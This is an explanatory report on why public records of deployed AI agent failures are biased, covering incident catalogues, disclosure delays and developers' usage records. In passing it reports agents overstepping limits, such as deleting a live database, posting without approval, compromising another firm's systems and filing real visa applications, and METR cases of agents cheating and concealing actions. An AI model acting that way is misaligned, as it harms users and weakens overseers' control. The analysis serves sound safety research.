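# Sampling and reporting biases in what is known about deployed agent failures

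## What a failure rate needs, and how records lose failures

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, querying a database, sending a message or filing a form. Many firms now give agents real work, and some of that work goes wrong. The public learns about these failures from incident catalogues, users' posts, usage records that AI companies publish, surveys, case studies and company statements. Each of these sources picks up failures from some people and some kinds of work more readily than from others, so none is a random sample of what agents do. The result is selection bias, which is error that arises when observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones. An insurer pricing cover for agents, or a firm deciding which tasks to hand over, needs to know how often agents fail at a given kind of work, and the public record does not show this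 directly.

### Runs, failures and incidents

A run is one attempt by an agent at one assigned task, from the instruction to the moment the agent stops. It may contain many tool calls, each a single action such as editing a file. A run is a failure if the agent did not do what it was asked, or did something it should not have done, whether or not harm followed. The model developer is the company that trains and serves the underlying model. The deployer is the company that puts an agent to work, often on a model that someone else developed.

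"Incident" is a narrower term, and sources define it differently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reserves it for events in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The paper adopts the definitions of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that editors compile from outside submissions, likewise includes "near harm" events (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

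Suppose a coding agent issues a command to delete a customer database and a permission check blocks it. Wei and Heim would call that an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it is at most a hazard. If instead the agent writes a broken function and the developer throws it away, the run has failed, but none of these definitions covers it. Here, an incident is a failure or attack that someone recorded as a distinct event, usually because it caused or nearly caused harm.

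Repetition also makes failures harder to count. Paeth and colleagues point out that one unchanged system can harm many people in nearly the same way, and that press reports often lump such cases together. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures about agents, gives each campaign a single record, however many parts it had. If a claims agent misreads the same clause 400 times, the 400 failed runs may therefore produce at most one entry.

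### From a count to a rate

A count is the number of failures that someone wrote down. A rate divides failures by exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Analysts can measure exposure in runs, hours, users or deployments, and the choice changes the rate. For example, if each of an agent's tool calls has a 0.02% chance of going wrong and ruining the run, the same agent fails in about 1% of runs that are 50 calls long.

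Automated driving faced this problem earlier. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes that involve automated vehicles. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the resulting counts do not measure comparative risk, because a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash. A study of Waymo's cars came closer to measuring it by calculating crash rates over 7.14 million miles without a human driver and comparing them with benchmarks for human drivers. This was possible because Waymo knew its own mileage. Even then, Lin and colleagues note, the comparison holds only if the roads and conditions match.

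Exposure is still only part of what separates a count from a rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that a raw count mixes how much people use a system, how often it does harm per unit of use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. For agent failures the relation is an identity, and it holds separately for each kind of use:

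**recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability**

The reporting probability is the chance that a failure, once it occurs, ends up in a given record. It depends on both the failure and the record, so the same failure can be very likely to appear in a company's internal log but have almost no chance of appearing in a public database.

An invented example shows how far the three factors can pull apart.

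| | Coding | Insurance claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 3% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 0.1% |
| Recorded failures | 500 | 3 |

The record holds 167 coding failures for every insurance failure, although an insurance run is three times as likely to fail. There are ten times as many coding runs, and a coding failure is fifty times as likely to be reported, so the ratio is 10 × 50 × ⅓, or about 167. Insurance accounts for 9% of the runs, 23% of the failures and 0.6% of the records.

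Dividing by exposure does not make the comparison reliable. Recorded failures per run are 0.05% for coding and 0.003% for insurance, so coding still looks about 17 times worse. An analyst also cannot recover the failure rate from the insurance figures alone. Three records in 100,000 runs are equally consistent with a failure rate of 3% and a reporting probability of 0.1%, or a failure rate of 0.006% and a reporting probability of 50%. Determining which is closer to the truth requires evidence from outside the record.

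The same ambiguity affects trends. If use stays level while the failure rate halves and reporting becomes four times as likely, the count doubles. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public attention to AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while individual events may draw less coverage as AI becomes routine. Reduced coverage could keep the count flat even while the failure rate rises.

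Harm from chatbots can increase while their failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many chatbot conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm contained replies that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The number rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which such a reply could have occurred rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's own figures, which the researchers extended to other companies' chatbots, and they rate their confidence as medium.

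### Six places where a failure can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The probability that a harm is reported is the product of the probabilities of passing each filter in turn. Because the funnel starts from a harm, it mostly leaves out the many failed runs that hurt nobody.

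Agent failures range from an insurer's agent applying last year's deductible and underpaying a policyholder by $180 to a coding agent deleting a company's live database, as one on Replit reportedly did in July 2025.

**Detection.** People notice the deleted database because the product stops working, but the underpayment is found only if the policyholder checks the sum or an auditor happens to pull the file. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found a similar gap in its own sources, because harms that build up slowly seldom produce a single event that anyone could report. Near misses are even harder to find, since someone must log an error that did no damage. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aviation, which has mature confidential reporting, with healthcare AI and content moderation,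 where the equivalents are less standardised.

**Attribution.** Somebody must then recognise the problem as an AI failure. A clerk who finds the underpayment may blame a bad form or a colleague's slip. Even when an event is serious, people can disagree about whether the AI failed. At Meta in March 2026, an in-house agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the approval of the engineer who had prompted it. Another employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could access sensitive data they were not authorised to see. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, which draws on reports by The Information and The Verge, a company spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee could have prevented the incident by checking. Posting without approval fits the definition of an agent failure,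 but a log based on the spokesperson's account might list only human error.

**Recording.** The harm has to be recorded, and the record has to survive. A production outage normally leaves tickets, messages and a written review, but the clerk may simply correct the payment. Technical evidence is also fragile. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring. If one system records the agent's actions and another records the payment, a later investigator may be unable to link them.

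**Disclosure.** The record must reach someone who will report it. The database's owner may complain in public, and its customers may ask why the service went down. An insurer that repays $180 has little reason to tell anyone outside. Rao and colleagues also list poor sharing of incident information among the problems common to every kind of monitoring they examined. Ezell and colleagues note that contributions to public incident databases are voluntary, and that these databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, that could help establish why it failed.

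**Capture.** A public report still has to get into an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues found, from the AI Incident Database's correspondence with its contributors, that most of them submit articles they happen to read. A failure that makes the news, such as a deleted database, is therefore probably more likely to be recorded than a complaint about a deductible on a consumer forum.

**Scope.** Finally, the event has to meet the database's rules for inclusion. The deletion qualifies for almost any database. The underpayment caused financial harm, so a database with broad rules could include it, but an editor might treat it as a billing dispute with too little evidence about the software.

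The table uses invented probabilities to illustrate the arithmetic. Each is the chance that a failure passes a filter, given that it passed all the filters above it, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The third column applies them to the 3,000 insurance failures from the earlier example.

| Filter | Underpaid claim: chance of passing | Left of 3,000 | Deleted database: chance of passing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
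| Detection | 20% | 600 | 100% |
| Attribution | 25% | 150 | 90% |
| Recording | 50% | 75 | 95% |
| Disclosure | 10% | 7.5 | 60% |
| Capture | 50% | 3.75 | 90% |
| Scope | 80% | 3 | 100% |
| **All six** | **0.1%** | | **46%** |

The two failures differ by no more than a factor of six at any single filter, but across all the filters the deletion is about 460 times as likely to enter the database. Even if the insurer repaired one filter by disclosing every failure it had recorded, the reporting probability for underpaid claims would rise tenfold to only 1%, and the database would still miss 2,970 of the 3,000. The table also shows why 5% for coding can only be an average, since coding failures include a few deleted databases and many small errors that a developer fixes and forgets.

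Real reporting probabilities can be lower than the invented ones. In the chatbot case, a search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents for 2024, compared with an estimated 2.4 million conversations with a bad reply, which is less than one in a million. People are very unlikely to report a poor answer in a private chat, so this figure should not be applied to agents, but it gives some idea of how small the product can become.

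Four skews affect the public record of agent failures, and they need different remedies. People in some occupations use agents far more than others, so their exposure to agent failures differs. Some use is visible to outsiders or to a model developer, while other use stays inside a deployer's systems. Published projects have mostly lasted long enough, or gone well enough, for someone to describe them, which creates survivorship bias. Firms also differ in whether they disclose the failures they know about.

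A skewed record can still establish that a kind of failure exists. One well-documented case of an agent destroying data with no attacker involved shows that this can happen, however likely or unlikely the case was to be reported. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't provide failure rates because it lacks denominators, but they use it to show what a security test called InjecAgent leaves out. All 1,054 of the test's cases depend on an attacker, while the registry contains 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered, so anyone who relied on the test alone would miss that whole class.

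A lack of recorded failures does not show that no failures occurred. In the invented example, the insurance agents fail 3,000 times, and three of those failures are expected to appear in the database. If each failure independently has the same 0.1% chance of being recorded, there is about a one in twenty chance that the database will contain no insurance failures.

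## Public catalogues of agent incidents

A handful of public catalogues record agent failures. The AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor cover harms from every kind of AI and draw mainly on news reports. Three newer catalogues cover only agents and depend heavily on what security researchers and model developers choose to publish.

### Catalogues filled from the news

People submit reports to the AI Incident Database through a public web form, citing an article or another public document. An editor reviews each report before adding it as a new incident or attaching it to an existing one. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that 96 named people had submitted more than 3,300 reports from about 1,200 web domains.

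A few people do most of this collecting. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Most submitters had sent one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. The database reflects their interests. For example, seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and a small team of editors submitted many of those reports. If one editor followed coding agents, their failures would be more likely to be reported than failures in a field that no editor followed.

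The number of reports per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is also a poor measure of public attention. The researchers heard from one prolific submitter who stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

Journalists choose which stories to cover before any submitter sees them. Richards and colleagues point out that the press favours surprising or controversial events, that submitters submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press, and that nearly all the articles are in English. The catalogue also covers much more than agents. In September 2026 the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured incident 1697, about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

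The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses software, rather than human submitters, to find incidents in the news. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the most common label among its articles. The document puts the daily yield of incidents and hazards at about 10 in one place and about 30 in another.

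This removes the quirks of individual submitters, but the monitor still includes only failures that get news coverage. It would almost certainly miss the underpaid insurance claim in the previous section. The software attaches new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to mistake later ones for a separate event. The monitor could therefore count an agent failure twice if it makes the news in May and again in July, when the company publishes its investigation.

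Trends in the monitor are also hard to interpret because the OECD switched from older machine-learning classifiers to language models in November 2024, and it was still re-annotating earlier entries when it wrote its description of the monitor. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the material into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while the number of harms stays the same if newspapers give more space to something else.

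### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026, draws on more than news reports. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. The search produced 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The researchers left another 52 leads out of the count because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

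Every record has a source and a supporting quotation. Kumar and colleagues did not reproduce the events, so the quotation shows only that someone made the claim. They labelled each record by how it became public and by whether a real party suffered a consequence, which they call realised harm. An "in the wild" record is an attack or attempted attack that someone observed. A "safety failure" is a case in which the agent went wrong without an attacker. Responsible disclosures are mostly weaknesses that researchers found in products and reported to the vendor.

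| Route to disclosure | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| **All records** | **487** | **184** | **38%** |

Whether a record involves harm depends almost entirely on the route by which the failure became known. This is unsurprising, since people usually hear about a failure in ordinary use because it hurt someone, while security researchers try to find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. The overall 38% share of records with realised harm therefore depends on how much each group publishes. If researchers had published twice as many responsible disclosures, with harm just as rare among them, the registry would hold 686 records, 186 of them with realised harm. The share would drop to 27% even though deployed agents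 had behaved no differently.

Kumar and colleagues base their main results on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, which excludes cases such as a person acting on what the system had written. Of these records, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. That share changes substantially when the researchers remove sources, so it is weak support for a general claim that one in four agent incidents causes harm.

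The largest source, an independent security research site called Embrace The Red, supplied 75 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without it, 81 of the remaining 261 records (31%) involve harm. The ten largest sources together supplied half the records but only 14 of the 81 harmful cases, and removing them leaves 67 harmful cases in 166 records (40%). Kumar and colleagues do not offer 40% as a corrected figure, and it would be a mistake to use it as one, because the remaining sources have their own reasons for publishing.

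The usual 95% confidence interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%. When the researchers resampled whole websites instead of single records, to allow for the similarity of records from the same site, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. Both intervals describe only the variation among disclosed events and don't account for failures that nobody disclosed.

Realised harm appears in 8% of the registry's records about assistants, 8% for agents that needed a person's approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The counts behind these shares suggest an explanation other than more autonomous agents doing more harm. The table below groups in-the-wild records and safety failures as "field records", and responsible disclosures and demonstrations as "researchers' records".

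| Autonomy shown in the event | All records | With harm | Field records | Harm among field records | Harm among researchers' records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval needed | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

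Field records make up 8% of the assistant group and 56% of the fully autonomous group, a rise nearly the same as the rise in harm. At every level of autonomy, harm is common in field records and rare in researchers' records. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share of records involving harm for the full catalogue as if each group had the same mix of routes. The steady rise disappeared, with shares of 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that needed approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

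Autonomy may still be dangerous. If fully autonomous agents did cause more harm in use, more of their records would come from the field, and giving every group the same mix of routes would remove a real effect along with a spurious one. The approval group contains only two field records, too few to support any adjustment. Settling the question would require the number of runs at each level of autonomy, or matched systems that differ only in autonomy, and the registry has neither.

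Kumar and colleagues compiled the registry from searches in English. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources do not report whether a safeguard worked, and people seldom publicise safeguards that held. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. This is a reason to look closely at which events they searched for and how they labelled them, though it does not discredit the records, which anyone can trace to their sources.

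### Delay and batch disclosure

Manifold Security, an AI-focused cybersecurity company, keeps a smaller list of incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. As of 30 October 2026, it contained 59 publicly reported incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action in an incident to the company's disclosure was 70 days. By Manifold's count, security controls caught 11 of the incidents, and companies disclosed 42 of them after the start of July 2026.

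The 11 cannot be used as a success rate for security controls, because the incidents that controls handled best are probably the least likely to appear. If a control stops an agent early, the company may have nothing to announce.

Some delay is reasonable. One technology executive who spoke to IT Brew called 70 days a long time, but accepted that the right delay depends partly on how long a company needs to fix a weakness. A security executive said that a company may often need to tell the software's users before it tells the public. But delay makes incident counts for the most recent months too low.

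To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose 100 incidents happen every month and companies eventually disclose all of them. Half of the undisclosed incidents come out in each 70-day period, so the median delay is 70 days. An analyst who counts the disclosed incidents on 30 October, treating each month's incidents as if they happened on the 15th, would find the following:

| Month of incident | Incidents that happened | Disclosed by 30 October |
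|---|---:|---:|
| May | 100 | 81 |
| June | 100 | 74 |
| July | 100 | 65 |
| August | 100 | 53 |
| September | 100 | 36 |
| October | 100 | 14 |

The number of incidents stays constant, but the number disclosed falls by more than four fifths over five months. Disclosure delays also bias the published median time to disclosure. An incident from 1 September can be in the ledger on 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 59 days, so recent months contribute only quick disclosures. Once the slower ones are added, the median for the same period will probably rise above 70 days.

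Counting by date of disclosure creates the opposite impression. The ledger has 17 disclosures for the year to the end of June 2026, about 1.4 a month, and 42 for the next four months, or 10.5 a month. Growing use of agents may explain part of the increase, and agents may have become more likely to fail, but companies also began looking for old incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, report that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A search like this can lead companies to disclose months of incidents within a few weeks.

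The number of incidents in a catalogue depends on its counting rule. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In May and August, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US government website instead of filling in a practice form. One catalogue could record this as a single October incident, another as events in May and August, and a third as 20 separate failures.

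That same month, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it began designing a process for reporting them to federal officials. If developers comply, they will disclose more incidents, and sooner. For a while, the count would include both the backlog of old incidents and promptly reported new ones, so it could rise steeply even if agents failed no more often than before. Reports that go only to officials might never reach a public catalogue.

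Vendors' announcements of rapid growth in incidents deserve some caution. On 18 February 2026, PointGuard AI (2026), another security company, launched a tracker listing nearly 80 incidents from 2025 and 2026. The company claimed in its press release that more than half had occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, although that period would not end for another 41 days.

PointGuard AI also lists the AI Incident Database among its sources, and Kumar and colleagues searched incident databases too. The same failure can therefore appear in several catalogues because of one original report. This affects capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases all of them missed.

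### Developers' tests and customers' deployments

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, catalogues a narrower class of failure. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, and grades each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it concealed. An honest mistake, such as applying last year's deductible to a claim, would not qualify.

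| Source | Incidents |
|---|---:|
| METR's own evaluations of models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies, anonymously | 2 |

For its catalogue of agent incidents, METR used an AI agent to search public documents and included every individual incident that they described in enough detail. It was more selective with its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating but kept only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. METR's own evaluations make up two fifths of the catalogue, but they would have made up about four fifths if it had listed 100 of those solutions.

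Anthropic's documents supply seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's, and 13 of the 21 concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that describes individual incidents in its system cards will contribute more incidents to the catalogue than one that reports only a summary or publishes nothing, so the difference does not mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often.

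METR believes that most of the 24 incidents from public documents happened during real use rather than in tests. The catalogue is still skewed by who observed and published the incidents, since METR and two model developers account for 42 of the 44. None of those 42 came from a hospital, bank or insurer reporting on an agent it had deployed on another company's model.

No agent in METR's 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Selection may also partly explain this reassuring finding, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be harder to catch, and its case would be less likely to reach METR. METR cautions that companies may have withheld or missed much more severe incidents.

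Developers can search their own records on a scale that outsiders cannot match. On 26 September 2026, Axios reported that AI agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere numbered at least in the tens of thousands, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Dividing the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger by that number would give a reporting probability only if both counts used the same definition of an incident, and a developer's internal count may include minor or blocked actions that Manifold would leave out.

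Agents run in far more places than developers' own systems. Matias and Zhang note that by early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations. Failures in customers' deployments reach the catalogues when somebody complains in public, as with the database deletion on Replit, which the Agent Incident Registry includes. But an insurer's faulty claims agent, for example, has no system card, and METR is unlikely to have tested it. Unless a customer, a court or a journalist makes the failure public, the people who compile these catalogues have no obvious way to learn of it.

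### Learning without rates

The people who maintain these catalogues can reasonably answer most of these objections by pointing out that they set out to prevent repeated failures, which does not require knowing failure rates. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he founded the AI Incident Database because companies were repeating one another's mistakes with no shared record of them. He modelled it on aviation, where investigators study each accident so that later crews can avoid repeating it. One well-described case can be enough to prevent a repeat. An engineer who reads that a coding agent deleted a live database can restrict her own agent's permissions without knowing how often such deletions happen.

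Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument and cite precedents. NASA warns that reports to its confidential aviation reporting system cannot show how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common. A public database of data breaches carries a warning that disclosure laws skew its contents. Enkrypt AI calls its *Agent Incident Registry* "CVE for agent incidents", after the scheme that gives each known software vulnerability a standard identifier. An identifier is useful because it lets everyone refer to the same event, even when the denominator is unknown.

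Engineers can learn little from an agent's failure without knowing why it happened, and the public record often lacks that detail. IT Brew reports that only 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database falls short as a technical resource, since news articles rarely explain how a system was built or why it broke. But they argue that it is good evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond after a failure. They compared similar incidents that did and did not draw a response. Having an identifiable company to blame did not reliably produce more accountability, and they found tentative evidence that harmed organisations received more substantial responses than harmed individual users.

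They also found that companies contribute little. Since 2023 the editors have tried to tag official responses from developers and deployers. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but 97% of those reports did not meet the database's definition of a response. The researchers found no responses for incidents in which a business or individual had deployed a large technology company's language model. Many firms now run agents this way, so the incidents most useful to deployers are among those with the least first-hand explanation.

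The maintainers' answer is also of limited use to a firm that can afford to fix only one of two known weaknesses. The firm needs some idea of which will cost it more, and that depends on frequency as well as severity. It can use case descriptions to decide what to test for, but it would have to estimate the frequencies from its own runs.

McGregor sometimes goes beyond the modest claim. In the same essay he calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", and he notes that The Guardian used its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". He also tells company lawyers that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the most effective way to measure this. A company's own log might support a claim that its products are getting safer if the company also recorded its runs and looked for failures equally hard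 each year. In a public catalogue, the number of incidents could fall because agents improved, or because journalists lost interest and companies stopped disclosing failures.

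## Usage records held by model developers

Incident catalogues start from failures that somebody noticed. A model developer's usage records can cover agents that journalists never write about, because an agent running on a hosted model sends the model a request at every step. However, these requests contain only part of what happened.

Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service agent on Claude, Anthropic's model, which it uses through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. A customer who bought two lamps at $60 each returns one. The agent makes five tool calls to look up the order, read the return record, check the refund policy, issue a refund and email a confirmation. On 1 October, it refunds $120 instead of $60. The retailer's accounts team finds the mistake on 5 November, when it checks October's refunds against the returned stock.

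Anthropic receives the retailer's instructions to the agent, the conversation so far and any results the retailer's software returns from earlier tool calls. The model replies with a request to refund $120, and the retailer's software carries it out. The records of the payment, the stock count and the November correction stay in the retailer's systems.

### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

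Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used two kinds of records. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use to run agents. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and software grouped similar calls into clusters. Anthropic also analysed whole sessions from Claude Code, its coding agent, where it can follow the work from start to finish.

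In the API sample, 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures describe what agents were doing and how closely people supervised them, not how many of the actions were mistakes. The limits that Anthropic lists would affect any attempt to count mistakes in the same records, and most of them matter more for the retailer's agent than for a coding agent.

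Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session. The text inside a request partly makes up for this, since a sampled refund call may include the return record, which shows only one lamp. But the text covers only what came before the call. If the customer writes the next day to say she was refunded too much, her message may arrive as a new request with no visible connection to the old one. And if the retailer's software reads the return in one request and issues the refund in another, the refund call may contain little more than an order number and an amount, which would look ordinary. In Claude Code, by contrast, the failed test, the user's complaint and the second attempt are all in one session.

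A random sample of tool calls also over-represents runs with many calls. A coding run with 50 calls is ten times as likely as a refund run with five to supply any given call in the sample. If coding agents and refund agents completed equal numbers of such runs, coding would supply 91% of the calls. Anthropic found that software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls, but its share of runs may be different.

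Human review often happens where Anthropic cannot see it. A retailer might require a supervisor to approve any refund above $100 in its own software. The API records would then show an agent acting alone, and a wrong refund that the supervisor stopped would look the same as one that went through. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, it also found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, because a transcript can contain a person's words, such as a customer's message, without that person steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, but review that the records miss would raise the true figure.

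Usage records can also mix tests with real use. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades in its sample were ever executed, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were security evaluations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful retailer tests its agent before launch on 10,000 made-up orders, including awkward ones, and 8% fail. The agent then handles 10,000 real orders, of which 1% fail. An analyst who could not separate the two would find 900 failures in 20,000 orders, or 4.5%. That is more than four times the rate customers experienced, and it would make the retailer look worse than one that skipped the tests.

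Claude does the classifying because Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading the underlying data. A model that misread the return record while issuing a refund may well misread it again while grading that refund. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, which describes a pilot with outside researchers, says that a badly phrased question can also put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against asking Claude to name a problem in every conversation, because Claude will find one, however small, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong.

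For coding, Anthropic can check Claude's labels against some independent evidence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), a study of Claude Code, compared the labels with automatically recorded activity. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. For the lamp refund, the equivalent check would be against the retailer's stock count, which Anthropic does not have.

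To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any cluster with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers, which removes some kinds of work from the published results. Many retailers issue refunds, so a general cluster for refunds would probably survive. But an agent that settles reinsurance claims at three insurers might disappear, even if it made a million calls a month. Its calls would still count towards its industry's share of the total, but a reader would not learn what the agent did. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that research of this kind never examines an individual customer's behaviour, so it could not identify one retailer whose agent kept refunding too much.

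Privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster from the pilot to a popular open-source project, although they could not identify any user. Anthropic responded that it plans to substantially increase the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This is a sensible protection, but it will hide more of the specialised work that only a few firms do.

Finally, the study covers only one provider. If the retailer sends simple refunds to a cheaper model from another company and only the disputed ones to Claude, Anthropic sees only the harder cases. A failure rate calculated from Anthropic's records would then overstate how often the agent as a whole fails, and one calculated from the other company's records would understate it.

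### What contracts and hosting remove

Developers do not keep the data from some requests, so they cannot study it later. Under a zero data retention agreement, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store a customer's data after returning the model's response, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic approves these agreements one organisation at a time, for eligible APIs and for some business use of Claude Code. It still keeps the results of the safety classifiers that help enforce its usage policy, but these would be unlikely to reveal a mistake that does not violate the policy, such as an agent refunding $120 instead of $60.

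In June 2026 Anthropic made an exception for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required Anthropic or its cloud partners to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Thirty days would still have been too short for the lamp refund. The text from 1 October would normally have been deleted by the end of the month, five days before the accounts team opened its books.

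Many firms objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own internal use. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers and announced in September. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems still scan it for serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to build cyber weapons, but the warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Stripe, the payments company, says it will hold its conversation logs in its own cloud environment under its own controls.

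Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with zero retention. The arrangement applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list in *Covered Models* on 9 November 2026. In August, OpenAI announced its own system, which Willing describes as a way to monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

The firms that pressed hardest for control of their records handle money, medical information or legal secrets. Their records are therefore more likely to be missing from a developer's stored data than those of a hobbyist writing a game, and their agents' mistakes can do more damage.

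Who holds the records depends on hosting as well as on contracts. Anthropic says that if the retailer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, any retained data stays in Amazon's cloud, and if it buys through Google's Agent Platform, the data stays in Google's. With Claude Platform on AWS, however, Anthropic handles the retained data, as it does for direct customers. Knowing that a firm runs Claude "on Amazon" is therefore not enough to tell who holds its records. The February study drew on Anthropic's public API, so it probably excluded customers who use Bedrock or Google's platform.

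A firm can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and send requests to it on the firm's own machines. The developer receives none of those requests. It may know how many times people downloaded the model, but not how often they run it.

### Accounts missing from published studies

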